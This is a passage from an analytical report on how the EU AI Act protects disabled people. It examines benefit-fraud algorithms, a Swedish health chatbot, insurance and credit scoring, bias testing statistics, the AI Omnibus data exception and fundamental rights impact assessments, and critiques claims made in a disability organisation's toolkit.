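Noori's account of Denmark relies on a November 2024 Amnesty International report. The benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, reportedly uses up to 60 models to flag possible fraud, and Amnesty obtained partial access to four. Amnesty warned of a risk of discrimination against disabled people, migrants and people on low incomes. Noori does not give a figure for how often the agency flags disabled people, and partial access to four models is not enough to establish one.

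Amnesty's interviews are better evidence of how it feels to be scrutinised. A representative of a Danish disability organisation said that repeated questioning can cause stress and depression. One woman described her humiliation when a social worker assessing her need for personal assistance stayed in her home to time the help she needed, even while she showered. But an agency can carry out that kind of assessment just as intrusively without an algorithm.

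Amnesty says the Danish system could count as social scoring, which the AI Act bans, but the authorities disagree. The ban covers scores based on people's behaviour or characteristics over time if the scores lead to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The European Commission gives the example of an employment agency that uses marital status or data on chronic illness to decide which unemployed people get support. Checking benefits is less clearly an unrelated context for benefits data, so Amnesty's argument probably depends on what other data the Danish models use and how severe the consequences are.

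Noori's other two cases come from outside the EU, where the Act does not protect claimants. Serbia's Social Card registry combines data from several government databases and flags cases for social workers to review. According to Amnesty, some people lost assistance because of incorrect data, and social workers often deferred to the system even when they knew the data was wrong. Roma and disabled people were particularly affected. Correcting the records and giving social workers more authority would help whether or not the registry counts as AI.

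In the UK, police passed information and video footage of disabled protesters to the authorities that decide on disability benefits. Noori's heading mentions facial recognition, but he describes only this sharing and acknowledges that such practices do not require AI. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports a comparable practice in France, where police request several thousand benefit checks a year on mere suspicion. A ban on risk scores would not affect this arrangement, which the group challenged in court in November 2026.

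### The Swedish health chatbot

Noori's main example from health care concerns accessibility rather than unusual data. Sweden's health advice line, 1177, introduced a chatbot as an additional way to contact the service. Researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm evaluated it and found that people with various disabilities could not use it properly. Noori worries that patients who rely on such a tool may not get timely and accurate care.

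This was an accessibility failure. A chatbot can give equally accurate medical answers to every group in a test and still be useless to someone whose screen reader cannot find the text box. Comparing error rates would not reveal this problem unless disabled people took part in the test.

The chatbot probably falls outside Annex III. A chatbot that answers questions or passes a patient to a nurse does not evaluate who is eligible for health care, and the triage entry covers only emergencies. It would probably fall within Annex III if it ranked emergency patients by urgency, or if an authority used it to refuse people a service. If it assesses symptoms, it might still be high-risk as a medical device.

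If the chatbot is not high-risk, the Act's accessibility duty does not apply to it, but the older Web Accessibility Directive, which covers public bodies' websites and apps, should. The example therefore supports EDF's demand for accessible AI, but it is weak evidence that classifying more systems as high-risk would have helped.

### Insurance and credit

An insurer sets a premium by estimating what a customer is likely to cost. Suppose a life insurer promises to pay €100,000 if a customer dies within the year, and estimates the chance of that at 0.2%. The expected payout is €200, and the insurer adds its costs and profit to that. If its model estimates the chance at 0.4% instead, the expected payout doubles to €400.

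An insurer may use disability directly, for instance by asking about diagnoses. It may also use a proxy, a characteristic that often goes together with disability, such as long absences from work or regular purchases of certain medicines. Deleting the diagnosis from the data does not prevent the use of proxies, because the model can still raise the price for people who have those characteristics. A disabled person whose condition does not shorten their life then pays more for a risk they do not have.

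Whether it is unfair to charge more for a well-documented risk depends on what insurance is for. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which binds the EU, requires states to prohibit discrimination in health and life insurance, which insurers must provide in a "fair and reasonable manner". That wording does not clearly require equal premiums.

The Act's insurance entry covers AI systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. According to its preamble, these systems can seriously affect people's livelihoods and health, and lead to financial exclusion and discrimination. That is a good reason to include these two products, but it does less to justify excluding all other insurance. Travel insurers also ask about medical conditions, and a disabled person who cannot get affordable cover may be unable to travel.

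The European Disability Forum (EDF) offers almost no direct evidence on insurance. Noori's toolkit lists premiums among high-risk uses but gives no case of an insurer's software harming a disabled customer. EDF's list of AI publications up to November 2026 has no title on the subject. One reason may be that private insurers can usually keep their pricing models secret, whereas journalists could get Cnaf's code through freedom-of-information law. The lack of cases is therefore only weak evidence that insurers treat disabled people fairly, but it also leaves EDF with little to support an argument.

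Noori takes an example about credit from a paper by Reuben Binns and Reuben Kirkham on equality and data protection law. If a bank uses the way applicants capitalise words to judge whether they will repay a loan, people with dyslexia may get worse scores for reasons unrelated to money. Noori calls capitalisation an irrelevant criterion. A model would use it because it may predict missed payments across all applicants, but the prediction can still be wrong for an applicant with dyslexia. Noori names no bank and gives no number of people refused, so the example shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is. The Act treats credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, except for fraud detection.

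### What a claimant can do

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If an agency cuts someone's benefit, that person could learn that a risk score led the agency to check their case and which facts led to the cut.

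Noori overstates Article 86 in telling EDF's members that people have a right to know how the AI "reasoned". The article does not entitle anyone to the source code or to other claimants' results. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, which excludes AI in medical devices and AI used to price travel insurance. EU or national law may restrict it further.

An agency that uses fraud scores can argue that choosing someone for a check is not yet a decision with significant effects. Cnaf has argued in the GDPR case that a check only obliges a claimant to answer questions. The Defender of Rights rejected this, citing the anxiety, intrusion and stigma involved. If courts accept Cnaf's view, a person who is investigated and cleared may have no right to an explanation. As with Ofqual's grading formula, it is also uncertain whether Cnaf's model counts as AI under the Act.

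Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a disability organisation can complain on the basis of testimonies from its members. But an unfair result alone does not prove a breach, and the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision. Article 85 provides no compensation and does not restore a benefit, so a claimant who has lost money still needs to appeal against the decision, usually within a short deadline.

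The high-risk rules for these systems have been postponed to December 2027, so older laws are more useful for now. Claimants can request their personal data under the GDPR, and Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* describes such a request as the only way to obtain a Cnaf score. In France, Espace de droits, a website supported by several of the organisations in the court case, offers tools for making appeals, requesting explanations and accessing data. Discrimination law can also shift the burden of proof to the agency. In the Cnaf case, the Defender of Rights accepted that the applicants had produced enough evidence to shift it, even though they had seen only old versions of the code.

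## Bias testing and fundamental rights impact assessments

Appeals and complaints help people only after a system has harmed them. Noori and EDF also want the provider to test its system for bias before selling it, and they want any organisation that plans to use the system to first assess how it could affect people's rights.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the AI Act sets standards for the data that developers use to train a high-risk system, adjust it (validation data) and check how well the finished system works (testing data). The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must examine it for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. They must also identify gaps in the data, such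 as a lack of data about disabled people.

Article 10 does not mention disability, and the recital that explains it names only racial and ethnic groups as examples. Noori tells EDF's members that the duty covers bias against persons with disabilities. This is a reasonable reading, but a provider could compare applicants only by sex and age. He therefore has good reason to ask members to push for thorough testing that covers disability.

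It is less clear whether providers must test for bias based on a combination of grounds, such as race, sex and disability. In the 2016 case *Parris*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the employment equality directive does not cover discrimination that arises only from a combination of two grounds. The reference to fundamental rights in Article 10 of the AI Act is broader and might cover such discrimination.

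Article 10 also regulates data rather than results, and balanced data does not guarantee equal results. Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap. The provider's technical documentation must state which measures the provider used to test for discriminatory effects and how accurate the system is for the specific groups it is meant for. But the provider shows this documentation to authorities, not to the public.

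### A hate speech filter and an age estimate

Noori illustrates bias with software that scores how positive or negative a text is, from −1 to +1. In *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021), Venkit and Wilson tested one such tool, TextBlob, on a few short sentences. "My neighbour is a tall person" scored 0. Replacing "tall" with "mentally handicapped" lowered the score to −0.10, and replacing it with "blind" lowered it to −0.50. Noori imagines a hate speech filter that deletes anything scoring below −0.30. It would delete the sentence with "blind" and keep the one with "mentally handicapped", the more offensive term.

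The cut-off is Noori's own. Venkit and Wilson did not build a filter, but they tested two programs that detect toxic comments, which are closer to what a social media platform might use. They took posts about disability from Twitter and Reddit and replaced "disability" and "disabled" with other terms. One program gave the tweets an average toxicity score of 0.30 with everyday terms such as "deaf", "blind" and "autistic", and 0.13 with clinical terms such as "hearing loss", the same as with terms for people without disabilities. A filter like this would mostly penalise the words that many disabled people use about themselves. But the everyday terms also included "mentally handicapped", so part of the higher score may be justified.

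In a follow-up study, *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) wrote 1,920 test sentences and concluded that all six tools they tested were significantly biased. Their figures support this better for some tools than for others. Everyday disability terms lowered TextBlob's score by an average of 0.21, while clinical terms made no difference. Clinical terms lowered the score from Google's tool by 0.04, but ordinary adjectives such as "new" and "big" lowered it by 0.05, so this result is little evidence of a bias against disability. All six tools are also several years old, and a platform that moderates posts with a newer language model may get different results.

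Noori presents the filter in his chapter on high-risk AI, but Annex III has no entry for content moderation, so Article 10 would not apply to the filter. Platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, such as giving users reasons when they remove a post. If an employer used the same scores to rank job applications, the system would be high-risk.

The ETICAS Foundation's test of an age-estimation algorithm on people with Down's syndrome is a better fit. Noori points out that errors as large as 16 years could lead a service to treat an adult as a child. ETICAS ran the test without telling the company, so outsiders can sometimes find bias without the provider's help. But Noori does not report how many people ETICAS tested or the average error. He also does not give the errors for people without Down's syndrome, so readers cannot tell how much worse the algorithm works for people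 with it.

It is unclear whether this kind of software is high-risk. Annex III covers systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to categorise people by "sensitive or protected" characteristics. EU law protects people from age discrimination, which suggests that age is one of these characteristics. However, a recital explains this entry by referring to the list of sensitive data in data protection law, which does not include age.

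### Why a test can miss discrimination

Researchers can write as many test sentences as they like, but a provider that tests its system on real people may have very few disabled people to compare with everyone else.

In an invented example, a hiring tool screens 2,000 applicants, 40 of whom have disclosed a disability. The tool passes 7 of the 40 applicants who disclosed a disability (17.5%) and 588 of the other 1,960 (30%). At the 30% rate, 12 of the 40 would have passed.

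The gap looks large, but some or all of it could be chance. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, gives a range of plausible values for the true pass rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of applicants, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 7 passes out of 40, the interval runs from about 9% to 32%. This range includes 30%, so the test cannot rule out equal treatment. It also cannot rule out that disabled applicants pass less than a third as often as others. The provider could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", but an authority should not accept this as proof that the tool is fair.

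Splitting the group by type of disability makes the problem worse. If 8 of the 40 applicants are blind and one of them passes, the interval for the blind applicants' pass rate runs from about 2% to 47%. But if everyone is kept in one group, good results for wheelchair users can obscure the tool's failures for blind applicants.

More applicants would help. If 70 of 400 disabled applicants passed, the interval would narrow to between 14% and 22%, clearly below 30%. But if disabled people still made up 2% of applicants, the provider would need 20,000 applications. Even then, the test would not show whether the two groups were equally qualified. The provider would also count applicants who had not disclosed a disability as non-disabled, which could make the gap look smaller than it is.

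A provider can avoid some of these problems by submitting the same application twice with only one detail changed, such as an award from a disability organisation. Venkit and Wilson used essentially this method on sentences. The method needs no health data and works for rare disabilities, but the tester must be able to change the detail without changing anything else. This is easy in a résumé and much harder in a recording of someone with a speech impairment. The method also misses accessibility problems like those of the Swedish health chatbot.

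Large amounts of data can also mislead. In Jutta Treviranus's test with the woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards, more data only made the self-driving models more confident in their mistake. Additional data can improve a system's average accuracy while making it worse for someone unusual, and a provider that measures only the average would record this as progress. Article 10 would not apply directly to a self-driving car, because the Act leaves the detailed requirements for vehicles to EU vehicle law.

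### Using disability data to find bias

To compare pass rates, someone has to know which applicants are disabled. EU data protection law usually treats this as health data, which organisations may process only in specific circumstances. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act created an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who could use sensitive data without consent if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including anonymised or artificial data, would not work. They had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

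The AI Omnibus moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it. Under the same conditions, it now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, such as employers and benefits agencies, and the providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The article states that the wider permission does not oblige anyone to test for bias.

In its June 2026 briefing, the European Disability Forum (EDF) agrees that organisations must find and correct bias, but objects to this way of doing it. Companies and public bodies would largely decide for themselves when they need sensitive data and how much. EDF argues that a ban on reusing the data achieves little if nobody checks whether it is followed. EDF adds that industry, not civil society, pushed for the change. The European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions have also warned that the change could normalise collecting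 sensitive data on a large scale.

Developers of sign language or speech recognition software need recordings of deaf people or people with unusual speech. EDF also fears that companies will treat improving these products as bias correction and use the recordings without consent or payment. This risk is plausible for existing speech recognition that works badly for some people, because retraining it could count as bias correction. Article 4a would be a much weaker basis for building a new product, since it permits only what is strictly necessary to deal with bias.

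According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, the change is needed because deployers can cause bias too, and because AI outside the high-risk list, such as software that assesses applications for public permits, can also discriminate. The point about deployers is convincing. An employer who raises the pass mark of a hiring tool may exclude more disabled applicants, and the provider would never see it. Requiring consent would not solve this, because job applicants may not feel free to refuse a prospective employer, and a test that leaves out everyone who refuses may produce the wrong result.

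Extending the permission to every AI system, whatever its risk, is harder to justify. The EU's data protection bodies did not oppose an extension in their January 2026 opinion. According to the National Law Review, they recommended a clearly limited scope, strong safeguards and a test of strict necessity. The final law includes the strict necessity test but has a very broad scope.

The timing also supports EDF's complaint that the Omnibus gives organisations new permissions rather than stronger duties. Organisations have been able to use the data under Article 4a since July 2026, but the duty to examine high-risk systems for bias does not start until December 2027. According to the recitals, providers need time to prepare. That is reasonable for providers, but it does not explain why organisations that will never have to test may also use the data.

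One of the safeguards in Article 4a may make testing less reliable. It bars organisations from sharing the data with other parties, so ten employers who use the same hiring tool apparently cannot combine their records on disabled applicants. They could share totals, but a total for one or two blind applicants might identify someone. The safeguard also makes it difficult to give the data to an independent auditor, although Noori recommends outside audits of AI in essential services. EDF's briefing does not discuss this conflict between privacy and independent testing.

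Noori objects that some uses of AI are wrong however accurate the system is, so even a perfect bias test could not show that a use is acceptable. The more accurately software detected depression from applicants' voices, for example, the more it would reveal about those who had chosen not to disclose their condition. An organisation therefore also has to ask whether it should use a system at all.

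### What a benefits agency must assess

In November 2021 EDF joined more than 100 other civil society organisations in a statement calling for organisations to be required to carry out and publish a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using any high-risk system. The Commission's draft had no such requirement. Parliament added one in 2023, but the final version, Article 27, is narrower than the civil society groups wanted.

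Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It covers only systems listed in Annex III and exempts those for critical infrastructure. A private company that uses AI to hire staff does not normally need to do an assessment. This is a serious gap because much of EDF's case concerns hiring.

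Suppose a benefits agency wants to use software that recommends who should receive a disability allowance. Before first using it, the agency must describe:

- how its staff will use the recommendations;
- how long and how often they will use the software;
- which groups it is likely to affect, such as people whose condition changes from month to month;
- the specific risks to these groups, for example that the software treats a good month as recovery;
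- how staff will oversee the software;
- what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The agency can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider, but must update it when circumstances change. The agency sends the results to the market surveillance authority and, as a public body, must also put a summary in the EU database, where disability organisations can read it.

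The agency does not need the authority's approval, and Article 27 does not say when a risk is too high. An agency could admit that its software may wrongly refuse people with changing conditions, promise that staff will be careful, and start using it. Its written admission could still help a claimant later, because the agency would find it difficult to argue that nobody had foreseen the problem.

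Noori's 2025 toolkit wrongly says that Article 27 requires developers to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty falls on the deployer, in this case the agency. The toolkit gets this right later in the same section, where it advises disability organisations to approach public authorities, banks and insurers, but a reader who stops at the first paragraph could easily write to the developer instead.

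The toolkit also says that developers "must consult" representatives of marginalised groups, such as disability organisations. Article 27 contains no such duty. Recital 96, which Noori cites, says only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups where appropriate. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own.

Disability organisations have a better argument against a public agency, because the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD) requires governments to consult them closely on decisions that concern disabled people. Article 27 of the AI Act contains no such obligation. Buying software that helps decide who gets a disability allowance would seem to be a decision of this kind. The agency might reply that the purchase is an administrative matter, and a disability organisation may not be able to enforce the Convention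 directly in court.

### The missing template

The Act requires the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, to produce a template for fundamental rights impact assessments. It had not done so by October 2025, according to Noori. The Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, still states that the AI Office "shall develop" the template and sets no deadline. The AI Office may have published it since.

Deployers need help with fundamental rights impact assessments. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts for a December 2025 report. Many people who work with high-risk AI did not know how to assess or reduce its risks systematically, according to the EU asylum agency's summary, *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025). Noori fears that the assessments will become a formality, so he advises EDF's members to promote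 templates written by civil society groups.

The Omnibus makes this more likely in one respect. The template must be a questionnaire that helps deployers comply "in a simplified manner", possibly through an automated tool. Deployers may also refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment they often have to write, but only where it already meets a requirement of Article 27. This saves an agency from describing the same software twice. But an assessment that focuses on personal data may not cover whether a blind claimant can use the online form. A good template would include specific questions about disability and require the agency to say how many disabled people took part in the provider's tests.

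Neither EDF's June briefing nor its shorter *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* mentions the changes to Article 27. EDF has prepared a 2026 edition of Noori's guide. EDF's webinar announcement, *The AI Act in 2026*, lists the new dates and the changes for anti-discrimination bodies among its topics, but not impact assessments. It does not indicate whether the new edition corrects the passage about developers.

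The Article 27 duty starts in December 2027, and an agency that already uses its system by then may have until August 2030.

### What equality bodies can obtain

Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies (public institutions that help people facing discrimination) must go through the market surveillance authority to request documents about high-risk AI. The European Disability Forum argues that this authority treats bias like a product defect and has little expertise in discrimination, so it may not understand why an equality body needs a particular document.

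An equality body can get the results of an impact assessment from the market surveillance authority without much extra delay, because deployers already have to send them there. Getting a provider's test results for disabled people could take longer, because the authority may first have to request them from the company, and the Omnibus sets no fixed deadline for this.

The amended article also has some advantages that EDF's briefing does not mention. It no longer limits requests to systems listed in Annex III, so equality bodies may be able to ask about AI in medical devices too. They can still ask the market surveillance authority for a technical test if the documents do not show whether a system discriminates. For the hiring tool with 40 disabled applicants, a test could be more useful than the provider's own figures because the authority could submit hundreds of matched applications.

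A 2024 EU directive, separate from the AI Act, required member states by June 2026 to give equality bodies effective access to the information they need to investigate discrimination. For disability, the directive covers employment but not social benefits. An equality body should therefore still be able to question an employer directly about a hiring tool. National law determines whether it can do the same with a benefits agency.
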